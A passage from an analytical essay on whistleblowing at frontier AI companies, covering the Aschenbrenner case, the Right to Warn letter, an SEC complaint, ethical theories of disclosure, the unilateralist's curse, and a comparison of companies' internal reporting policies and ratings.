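The hack makes Aschenbrenner's concern more credible, but it does not show why OpenAI fired him. Both sides agree that he wrote to the board and shared a document with outsiders. They disagree about whether the memo led OpenAI to fire him rather than just warn him, and the only public evidence on that is his recollection and a spokesperson's denial. As with Margaret Mitchell at Google, the company could cite a rule, whatever other reasons its managers may have had.

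Aschenbrenner would have had trouble finding a law to protect him. A memo to directors could count as a report under California's statute, but only if it concerned a breach of law. He was warning of a danger, and he does not seem to have alleged that weak security was illegal. He did better financially than most people who lose a job over a memo can expect to. He published a long essay on the future of AI that June and started a hedge fund, which managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into* (Goldman, 2025).

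### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher. The six anonymous signers were all from OpenAI, and four of them still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. This pattern is consistent with a fear of retaliation among OpenAI staff, though some may simply have wanted to avoid publicity. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, another prominent AI scientist, endorsed the letter.

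The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and the quality of their safeguards, but have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. Until governments can supervise the companies properly, they said, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, and confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking out. Ordinary whistleblower protection does not solve this, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. An engineer who reported a dangerous test result might have no protection if no law prohibited the release.

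They asked companies to make four commitments:

1. The company will not use contracts to forbid criticism about risks, and will not take away earned pay or equity from people who voice it.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns with those bodies or with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
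4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signers qualified the last of these by accepting that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, they should try it first. Until then, they wrote, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public. This gives a company that agrees to the principle a reason to build a good reporting channel, since without one it would have to tolerate public disclosures.

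The letter also contains no test of when a process is adequate or has failed, and no time limit. Suppose the engineer's company had made all four commitments, and she sent her test results to the board through the anonymous channel. If the model is due out in two weeks and the board takes a month to consider the results, the process has not exactly failed, but it will finish too late to be useful to her. New York's law lets an employee skip her supervisor when a serious danger is imminent, and the letter would have been better with a similar exception.

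Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained instead that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. The complaint is partly fair, because nobody can investigate a general accusation. But the signers' main point was that confidentiality agreements kept them from giving details. Twelve days earlier, OpenAI had released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it, but not from their promises to keep its secrets. The letter is therefore better evidence that staff felt unable to speak than that OpenAI's models were dangerous.

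### The complaint to the securities regulator

One or more anonymous whistleblowers also filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and on 1 July 2024 their lawyer wrote to the agency's chairman to ask for an investigation. The letter became public on 13 July. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) summarised its main allegations: that OpenAI's agreements prohibited employees from reporting securities violations to the agency and made them waive any reward for doing so. The whistleblowers also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

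The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids companies to impede people from communicating with the agency about possible securities violations. The rule was a clever choice because the wording of the contracts could itself violate it, so the complainants did not have to show that any AI model was dangerous or that OpenAI had cheated an investor. Fixing the wording later does not fully protect a company. In 2015 the SEC penalised the contractor KBR over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to correct it and contact employees who had signed it. In January 2024 the bank J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million for violating the same rule.

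The whistleblowers' law firm also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News. That law protects people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, but it would not cover a report of a danger that breaks no law.

The exit papers that Vox published support the complaint only in part. The release expressly allowed a former employee to file charges with any state or federal agency and to give it information. But another paragraph, which had no exception for regulators, forbade her to disclose "proprietary information", including the company's policies, practices and staffing, without written consent from the chief operating officer. She also gave up any money from claims that an agency might pursue on her behalf. A good lawyer might have told her that the permission to talk to agencies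 overrode the rest, but an employee with seven days to sign might easily have concluded that she needed to ask OpenAI first. The complainants had also sent the SEC other agreements, whose wording may have been more restrictive.

OpenAI replied that it had already made "important changes" to its exit process and that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with government authorities (Press Herald, 2024). In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, still asked for copies of the revised agreements (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought the company's permission to give information to federal authorities, and how often OpenAI had agreed.

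Grassley was also concerned about a Washington Post report on GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Employees had told the newspaper that the company "squeezed" its safety tests to meet a launch date it had set itself. An OpenAI spokesperson said that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The accusation was more specific than anything in the Right to Warn letter, because it concerned a named model and a particular set of tests. It also resembles the engineer's case, because a company can hurry its own tests without breaking any law.

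### The Senate hearing and what OpenAI conceded

Insiders testified in person before Congress on 17 September 2024, when a Senate subcommittee on technology held a hearing on "insiders' perspectives". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists Saunders, Mitchell and Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who had dismissed Altman, among the witnesses. Most insiders who had spoken up since 2020 had done so through leaked emails, social media posts and interviews. At the hearing, senators could question the witnesses directly, and their statements went into the official record.

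Saunders had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff (Saunders, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He told senators that "security was not prioritized when I was at OpenAI" (Broadband Breakfast, *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management*, 2024). Aschenbrenner's memo had raised the same concern, so Saunders's testimony made it harder for OpenAI to dismiss the memo as the grievance of one employee it had fired. Matt Knight, the company's head of security, had told the New York Times that summer that OpenAI "started investing in security years before ChatGPT". Both statements could be true, since a company can invest in security for years and still put product launches first.

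OpenAI had adopted most of the Right to Warn letter's first commitment, on criticism and earned equity, before the letter appeared, so the credit belongs to the press reports and the staff's reaction to them. The company kept exceptions for mutual clauses and retained its power over share sales. Its whistleblower policy also met part of the letter's request that staff be free to raise concerns with regulators. This was a modest concession, because federal rules already forbade OpenAI to obstruct reports to the SEC, but employees can at least learn of that right from a written policy. Senator Grassley later introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, and his office said 22 groups had endorsed it in a single letter.

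OpenAI's statements in May and July did not cover employees who publish confidential evidence after other routes have failed. Companies have the most reason to refuse a commitment not to retaliate against these employees, because they would be giving up the right to punish disclosures without knowing what those disclosures would contain. The engineer would need this commitment if her board ignored her and no regulator could stop the release.

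## The case for outsiders raising the alarm when insiders are worried

An employee who cannot safely publish what she knows may hope that someone outside the company will raise the alarm for her, as some outsiders already try to do. In November 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) wrote *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, which passed on a news report about staff fears over unreleased models. He demanded that the companies withdraw AI agents with internet access from the market until they had adequate safety measures.

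The reasoning behind such interventions has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People inside frontier companies see some dangers before anyone else does.
2. Contracts, pay, loyalty and fear for their careers keep many of them quiet.
3. The people exposed to the danger have not agreed to bear it.
4. Outsiders have less to lose by speaking.
5. So outsiders who learn that insiders are worried should pass on the warning and press companies and governments for answers.

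### What insiders know and what they keep quiet

Insiders see some things first because they work with models the public has never used and know which tests the company ran and which it skipped. For this reason, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called it reckless not to take them seriously, while conceding that their warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

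But insiders can know a test result without knowing whether AI will kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He presumably knows more about Anthropic's models than almost any outsider, but his estimate also depends on how fast the technology improves, what rivals do and whether safety methods that nobody has invented yet will work. He has little private information about any of that. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. That may be because they know more, or because people who expect AI to become enormously powerful join early and get promoted.

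The premise that insiders know more about the risks would be wrong if outside testers regularly found dangerous behaviour before company staff did, or if employees predicted their own models' failures no better than well-informed outsiders. The premise seems sound for test results and security lapses, but much weaker for estimates of extinction risk.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. This is weak evidence because a marketing agency ran the survey, the question grouped dangerous models with inaccurate ones, and the "AI workers" may have included few people from frontier companies.

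Loyalty and embarrassment probably matter too. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) describe whistleblowing as a trade-off between fairness and loyalty, and note that people who took part in questionable conduct often denigrate those who object to it. Grace (2021), on why people hesitate to voice alarm over AI, argues that those who take the risk of speaking up make it less embarrassing for others to follow.

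In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. Hubinger and Marks also gave their warnings under their own names while still working for Anthropic. So senior staff, at least, can say that AI might kill everyone without outsiders speaking for them, but confidentiality agreements still stop them from publishing the results of a particular test on a particular model.

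A good survey could refute even this narrower premise by showing that most frontier AI staff who had a serious concern reported it and received an adequate answer. AIWI has developed a survey of insiders with Coventry University that may help, although AIWI does not plan to compare companies.

### Consent, and what outsiders have to lose

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and gambling with people's lives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). This is a complaint about consent as well as danger, since companies have no right to risk other people's lives without their agreement.

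However, nobody can ask eight billion people for individual permission, and societies tolerate the risks of traffic and chemical plants without it. When those risks are acceptable, it is because a reasonably well-informed legislature has limited them and voters can replace the legislature. The premise would therefore fail, at least for a government's own citizens, if that government knew the companies' test results and risk estimates and had authorised the work. It would be weaker if most people accepted the odds after hearing a fair account of the risks and benefits.

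The appeal to consent also obliges outsiders to give the public accurate information, even if that turns out to be less alarming than the insider's fears. Critics accuse campaigners of exaggerating the risk, and people cannot make an informed choice about an exaggerated risk.

Outsiders usually have less to lose because they hold no equity in the company and have signed no confidentiality agreement with it, but they still run some risk. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information. If companies routinely sued their critics, the premise that outsiders have less to lose would also fail.

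A more awkward problem is that a warning is less convincing when the speaker gives up little to make it. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, and said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up that equity is some reason to believe he is sincere. An advocacy group loses much less by raising a false alarm, and may even raise money from it.

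With these qualifications, the argument gives outsiders more reason to press companies for answers than to repeat insiders' forecasts. A campaigner can ask which tests a company ran and who approved a release without knowing whether an insider's fears are justified.

### De George's conditions and Davis's complicity theory

Outsiders depend on insiders for information, so it matters when an employee may disclose what she knows and when she must. Many business ethicists think disclosure needs a special justification because employees owe their firm some loyalty. Others reply that employment is only an exchange of labour for money and creates no duty of loyalty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* explains.

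The business ethicist Richard De George proposed conditions for going public about the safety of a product, which Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes in full. In short, they are:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. The employee has told her superiors about her concern.
3. If they did not satisfy her, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.
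4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong.
5. There is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

She may go public if the first three conditions hold, and she must if all five do. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a looser version, in which she need only use as many internal channels as are reasonable given the danger and her own safety, and disclosure need only be likely to prevent the harm. An employee whose board will not meet until after the release would find this version easier to satisfy.

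The philosopher Michael Davis argued that an employee must speak out when she believes that her firm is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she publicly reveals what she knows. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* quotes him deriving the obligation "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". An employee may therefore have to speak even when it is too late to save anyone. Davis applied the theory to Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified about the *Challenger* space shuttle after its crew had died.

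Critics usually object that Davis's theory covers only current insiders. It excludes Edward Snowden and the tobacco industry whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand, whom most people would call whistleblowers. It also seems to let an employee escape the duty by resigning and keeping quiet, even if she spent years building the dangerous product.

### A 10% chance and no document

Suppose a researcher at a frontier company thinks there is a 10% chance that its next models will cause a catastrophe. She bases this on her judgement of the technology and of the people in charge, and has no document that proves it. Her managers and the board have heard her out and disagree.

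On De George's conditions, she may go public but does not have to. She may because she has used the internal channels, and a 10% chance of catastrophe should count as harm that the product "will" do. An engineer who thought an airliner had a 10% chance of crashing would not have to wait until a crash became more likely than not, and a catastrophe could kill far more people. She is not obliged to go public because she lacks documented evidence and cannot show that publicity would prevent the harm, since her company might ignore it, or stop while a rival carried on.

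This result is uncomfortable because the evidence De George wanted might not exist until after the catastrophe. His conditions suit cases like a defective car, where crash tests and memos can provide that evidence. For the gravest AI risks, they might never require anyone to speak up. A defender of his conditions could fairly reply that nobody should have to wreck their career over a judgement they cannot back up.

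De George thought that whether an employee must speak out depends partly on her chances of success and how much she would suffer for it. A competent advocacy group can improve her chances and help her cope with the consequences, which brings her closer to an obligation to speak, but it cannot supply the missing evidence.

Davis's theory is more demanding if imposing a 10% risk of catastrophe on people who have not agreed to it is itself a serious wrong. The company would then be doing wrong today, even if the disaster never came, and the researcher would be contributing by training its models. It would matter less that she has no document, because the test depends on what she believes. Relying on belief is also a weakness of the theory as stated, since a researcher whose fear was badly mistaken would have the same duty as one whose fear was sound.

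It is less clear what she would have to reveal. Her estimate adds little now that chief executives and senior researchers have issued similar warnings. The public would learn more from hearing that the board considered her objection and went ahead, and why. Her colleagues may have duties too. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* argues that silence alone can sometimes make a person complicit. This might apply to a colleague who knows what she knows but has no part in training the models.

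Two other approaches would require less evidence from her. Oxford University Press describes a view on which whistleblowing is justified whenever it increases people's autonomy, which fits the argument from consent. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) distinguishes theories that treat disclosure as an extraordinary act of conscience from those that treat it as an ordinary duty through which an organisation corrects itself. If it is an ordinary duty, she should have reported her 10% inside the company as a matter of routine, long before anyone considered going to the press.

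So it is probably permissible for her to speak publicly, provided she keeps dangerous details secret. The claim that she has a duty to speak is harder to defend, and depends mostly on whether imposing the risk is already wrong before any harm occurs.

### What could go wrong

Outsiders lack context and may misreport what they hear. Marcus did this in a small way when he relayed a report by Axios reporter Madison Mills. Mills wrote that many employees believed internal models could no longer be safely released, and cited "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates". Marcus turned this into "dozens of employees" who were "freaking out", but people familiar with a debate are not necessarily employees, and someone can think a model unsafe without panicking. He did warn that some of it might be public relations.

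Outsiders can avoid this kind of mistake by sticking to the original words and saying what they don't know. Companies can correct outsiders by publishing the missing context. An insider sees only part of her company too, so a lack of context is a reason to check a warning rather than ignore it.

Disclosure can also spread dangerous knowledge. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and published it as a protest against nuclear secrecy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg note in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that probably only four governments then had the secret, and that each had decided not to share it. At an AI company, the equivalent might be the exact questions that lead a model to give useful help with a biological weapon, or a trade secret that lets a less careful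 rival catch up.

Most warnings don't require such details. The public needs to know that the model gave the help and that the company skipped the retest, but not what the model wrote. The Right to Warn letter accepts that trade secrets need protection. If nobody would believe the claim without the details, the insider can show them to a regulator or a trusted expert instead of publishing them. Scientific journals have agreed to screen papers that are especially open to misuse, and advocacy groups could do the same with what insiders send them.

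Companies may also react to public pressure by telling their own staff less. If only a few managers can see test results, fewer people will notice the next problem. Platformer describes a related pattern in which, after idealistic employees speak out, the company dissolves their team and says the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

Increased secrecy is a real drawback of outside criticism, but if it were reason enough to stay silent, a company could prevent all criticism by threatening to become more secretive. Secrecy also hurts the company, because researchers work less well when they can't see one another's results. A confidential report to a regulator should provoke a weaker reaction than a newspaper story, so outsiders have reason to direct insiders to the regulator first when it has the power to act.

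### The unilateralist's curse

When any one of several well-meaning people can take a step that affects everyone, the person most optimistic about it decides for the group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when no one is biased.

In one model, several people each estimate the value of an action, such as a leak, to the common good. The errors in their estimates are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person acts if her estimate is above zero.

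If the true value of the leak is −1, meaning it would do harm, one person has about a 16% chance of misjudging it badly enough to go ahead. If *N* people have the same information and judge it independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.84<sup>*N*</sup>, or about 50% for four people and 82% for ten. A harmful leak may well happen even if nearly everyone at a company correctly judges that it would do harm.

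A person can correct for this by requiring a larger margin before acting. In one version of the model, when two people could each act, each should do so only if her own estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. People can also pool their information, defer to an institution or hold a vote. If a vote is impossible, each can imagine how it would go.

This is a serious worry about leaks, but Bostrom and colleagues concede that extra caution does harm where people are already too reluctant to act. Suppose fear silences 80% of the people who would otherwise speak. With four potential leakers, the chance of the harmful leak falls from 50% to about 12%, but the chance of a disclosure as beneficial as that leak is harmful, worth +1, falls from almost 100% to about 52%. If frontier employees are that frightened, urging them to be more cautious would suppress many warnings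 that the public needs.

Who gets a vote also matters. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions in the Vietnam War, although most of the officials who could have done the same presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote including outsiders might have supported him. They also raise the possibility that everyone affected by an action should have a say, but they don't settle the question. An AI catastrophe would affect people everywhere, so a poll of employees with equity in the company is a poor substitute for a vote of everyone affected.

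The same arithmetic applies to the companies. If five developers independently judge whether a harmful model, worth −1, is safe to release, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them misjudges it and releases it. Marcus proposes that no company release a model without an internal consensus that it is safe, but with five reviewers and a beneficial model, worth +1, there is also a 58% chance that at least one of them wrongly objects and blocks it.

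According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, people cite the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting. A manager who invokes it against a whistleblower should consider whether it also applies to the release. A researcher with a doubtful case can still apply the idea by asking a few people who know the facts, including some with no money at stake, and reconsidering if they all disagree with her.

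### Staying or leaving

A worried employee may do more good by staying at the company than by resigning to warn the public. The best argument for staying is that the company would probably replace her with someone less worried. She would also lose her access to unreleased models and her say in meetings about them, and her public statement might go unnoticed. If she spoke out without resigning, she might lose the trust of managers who would otherwise have listened. And if her safety work cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%, she would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of averting it, which is more than the expected good most people can do in any job.

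Hubinger's position shows that a person can take the danger very seriously and still stay at Anthropic. He wrote that he believed the company was "trying its best", but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people acts as intended.

Coxon made the case for leaving. In his resignation post, quoted by Axios, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone before the decade ends, and that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in the press. He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). If he is right about the race, the hoped-for cut from 10% to 9.9% may be imaginary. A safety researcher may make the models easier to sell, which funds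 a more dangerous next generation, and her presence may reassure people who ought to be worried. An employee with equity about to vest is also badly placed to judge whether she is staying for the good of humanity.

Bagiński and Buteau want worried insiders to speak publicly against the current course of AI development while still employed, and to press their employers to promise not to retaliate. Hubinger and Marks did part of this when they backed Coxon's warning. An employee who speaks out this way keeps her access and adds to public knowledge, but only as long as her employer tolerates it.

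Whether a worried insider should stay or leave depends heavily on her job. The case for leaving seems stronger for a researcher who accepts the 10% estimate and whose work mainly makes models more capable, because she has little to weigh against her contribution to the danger. Someone who can delay a release or insist on another test has a better reason to stay. To avoid fooling herself, she could write down now what would make her resign, such as a skipped test, and give the note to a friend who owns no shares in the company.

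## Reporting channels inside companies and help for insiders, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024, a month before Vox revealed the company's exit agreements, OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports at any hour. That October, it became the first frontier developer to publish its policy on raising concerns, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Most of its competitors still keep theirs private.

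### What the policies promise

The table compares five companies as of mid-2026. It draws on published policies and on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which combines public documents with companies' answers to a questionnaire. All five say they forbid retaliation.

| Company | Is the policy public? | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous reports | Who receives reports |
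|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Employees, contractors and others working for OpenAI | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Yes, and the company can reply | Managers, HR, Legal or Compliance; Compliance reviews safety concerns |
| Anthropic | Only the part on breaches of its safety policy | Employees, board members and apparently some research partners | Breaches of the safety policy | Yes, through an outside platform | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer |
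| Google DeepMind | No, but Google's code of conduct is | Employees and the extended workforce | Breaches of the code and of AI safety commitments | No two-way system disclosed | Several channels named in the code |
| Meta | Summary only | Meta staff | Breaches of law and company rules; a protocol on AI dangers is in preparation | Promised in the planned protocol | Under the planned protocol, a governance team and two senior AI managers |
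| xAI | No | Employees | Imminent threats to public safety; other details are private | Not disclosed | A designated overseer |

The institute cites Microsoft, which it does not grade, along with Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of openness about internal reporting. It says that such firms publish annual whistleblowing statistics, which none of the five companies in the table does. Company-wide statistics would show little about how Microsoft handles a warning about a particular model.

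OpenAI's policy is the most detailed. The version dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026) treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Staff who report misconduct should get an acknowledgement within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews the people involved, and the company normally gives an update within 30 days. A safety concern, such as a gap in testing or a weak safeguard, goes to the Compliance team, which reviews it with experts and may pass it to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

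Suppose the engineer whose managers skipped a round of tests worked at OpenAI. Under the policy, noncompliance with the company's Preparedness Framework is an example of a safety concern, while an intentional violation of a safety policy is misconduct. If she could show that her managers knew they were breaking the rule, she could ask for an investigation. But they sincerely thought the dangerous runs were noise, so she would probably get only a review. The reviewers could conclude that her managers had the authority to decide and had seen the evidence, and close the matter without judging whether the model was safe. The policy sets no deadline for a review, and even the 30-day update on a misconduct report would reach her about two weeks after the release.

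OpenAI reasonably argues that the lighter process suits safety concerns because they often involve good-faith disagreements that take a lot of context to resolve. Formally investigating each one would treat colleagues as suspects when they had only interpreted a test result differently. But a disagreement about a biological weapon should get a second opinion on the substance, and the policy doesn't guarantee one.

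The policy also lets staff report to outside authorities without telling the company first. This permission does not cover talking to journalists, and the policy lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct. Only the appendix for the European Union says that the law may protect a public disclosure, for instance when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act in time.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Separate, unpublished policies cover breaches of the law and other misconduct. When Anthropic published the document in December 2025, reports went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. A revision in early 2026 added more channels and a way for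 staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option is useful because an employee who isn't sure she has seen a violation may be reluctant to start by accusing somebody.

### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in Washington on 30 July 2025, according to the Whistleblowing International Network (WIN, 2025), which supported it. At the time, five of the six companies addressed had not published their whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*. More than 35 signatories joined the campaign, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics.

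AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out the campaign's two demands as levels. At Level 1, a company publishes the whole policy, including who investigates and how an employee can appeal. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as how many reports were made, how many people complained of retaliation, and what share of those who reported a concern later left. AIWI argues that none of this would reveal trade secrets, and points out that the chip-equipment maker ASML and the steelmaker Tata Steel publish their policies.

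Level 2 figures would need careful reading, because a company with few reports may have few problems or frightened staff. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. It found that firms with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines. This is only a correlation, since well-run companies may attract more reports, but it suggests that executives need not be ashamed of a high number.

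A year after the launch, Anthropic had published part of its policy and OpenAI had replaced a three-page document with a 13-page one. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had not published their policies in full, and no company had reached Level 2. Anthropic had come closest by promising to monitor compliance with its policy and commission internal and external reviews, but it had not promised to publish the results.

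It is hard to tell how much of this the campaign caused. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when AIWI sent its criticisms. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic had told the institute it planned to share more soon. AIWI praised Anthropic as the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal, but Anthropic published two weeks before SB 53 began to require large developers to provide an anonymous channel. Still, AIWI gave OpenAI detailed advice and found that the new policy wholly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations.

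### How a channel can exist and still fail

In most of the technology cases that AIWI has collected, the whistleblower raised the concern internally first and went to a regulator or a newspaper after that failed. These cases don't show that internal channels usually fail, because someone whose manager fixes the problem has no reason to go further and is unlikely to appear in the collection.

AIWI interviewed current and former frontier company staff and contractors, and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their employer's internal reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers were automatically told when an employee took the whistleblowing training, which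 could discourage employees from taking it.

AIWI gives no sample size or response rate for this research, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to answer a whistleblower support group. The marketing agency's survey of AI workers who kept quiet in meetings is no better a guide to frontier staff. So nobody outside the companies has a reliable estimate of how many frontier employees trust their channels. The companies could easily find out by surveying their staff. The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff at each company should agree, in an anonymised survey, with the statement "I can raise safety concerns without fear".

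An employee may trust the hotline but doubt the people who read the reports. Under the protocol Meta was preparing in mid-2026, all reports of catastrophic danger would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. They would understand the technical problem, but the Chief AI Officer may also be the executive whose decision the employee is questioning. Sending reports to company lawyers creates a different conflict. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, warns that these lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no duty to tell the government.

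A report may also never reach the board. OpenAI's Compliance team and the experts it consults decide whether a safety concern goes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and AIWI found no way for an employee to appeal that decision or go to the committee directly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee, but its published list of channels does not include the board. Employees might want that right in writing, since Leopold Aschenbrenner received a formal warning after sending his security memo to directors.

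Reaching top management does not guarantee a response either. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes sending a proposal to chief executive Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. By this account, nobody acted on it before Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, and the employee resigned. Management may have had good reasons to disagree with the proposal, but a better hotline would not have helped, because it had already reached the chief executive.

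Staff also watch what happens to colleagues who object. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026, after she opposed a planned feature for erotic content in ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue that such a dismissal discourages everyone still at the company, because almost nobody can prove it was retaliation. They may be right about the effect on staff even if OpenAI is telling the truth, since colleagues cannot see the evidence. Neither Koch, who runs AIWI, nor OpenAI is a disinterested observer.

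### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing arrangements on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. The items fall under five headings: reporting channels, protection for whistleblowers, investigations, governance of the system, and provisions specific to AI. The institute took most of the items from international guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and gave no points where it had no information. A company's overall score is the average of its scores under the five headings. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0.

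The differences among the top three scores mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although according to OpenAI's policy, the company can use the Integrity Line to talk to people who report anonymously. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google's.

Google's score also depends heavily on what it told the institute in private, because it has published no full policy. The institute gave it 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, a promise that outsiders cannot read. AIWI mentions an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three. The two assessments may have used different evidence and looked at different parts of the business, but such a large gap is a reason to be wary of both.

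OpenAI's answers show that a questionnaire can make a company's policy look stronger than it is. Asked whether its policy protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil society groups, OpenAI chose the option "Full" but added a note that the policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The institute gave it five points for public disclosure instead of ten.

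Most of the items measure what a company has promised, so a company can earn more than half the available points without showing that it has handled any report well. Every company scored zero for measuring whether its system works, for having it independently certified, and for monitoring for retaliation for a year after a case closes. On governance, Meta scored 2 out of 10, for its training programme, and all the others scored zero.

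Meta's treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, shows how much a company's conduct can differ from its policy. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote her memoir or disparage Meta, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta sought the ruling under a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. Her case does not concern frontier AI, but Meta's AI researchers may reasonably wonder whether the company would treat them differently. The institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but "undermined" by such enforcement.

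The institute assesses speak-up culture separately, using reported disputes, non-disclosure agreements and safety-related departures, but does not publish a score for culture alone. Seven outside experts grade each company's governance as a whole, including its legal structure. They gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Much of the evidence on culture comes from press reports, which puts companies whose staff talk to reporters at a disadvantage. The institute found no reported disputes at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it also found no public whistleblower policy there.

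### Audits and outside reviewers

If the engineer's company had internal auditors, it might not need her to report anything. An auditor could notice the missing round by comparing the tests the safety policy required with the tests the company ran. This works best if the auditors report to the board, not to the executives whose decisions they check.

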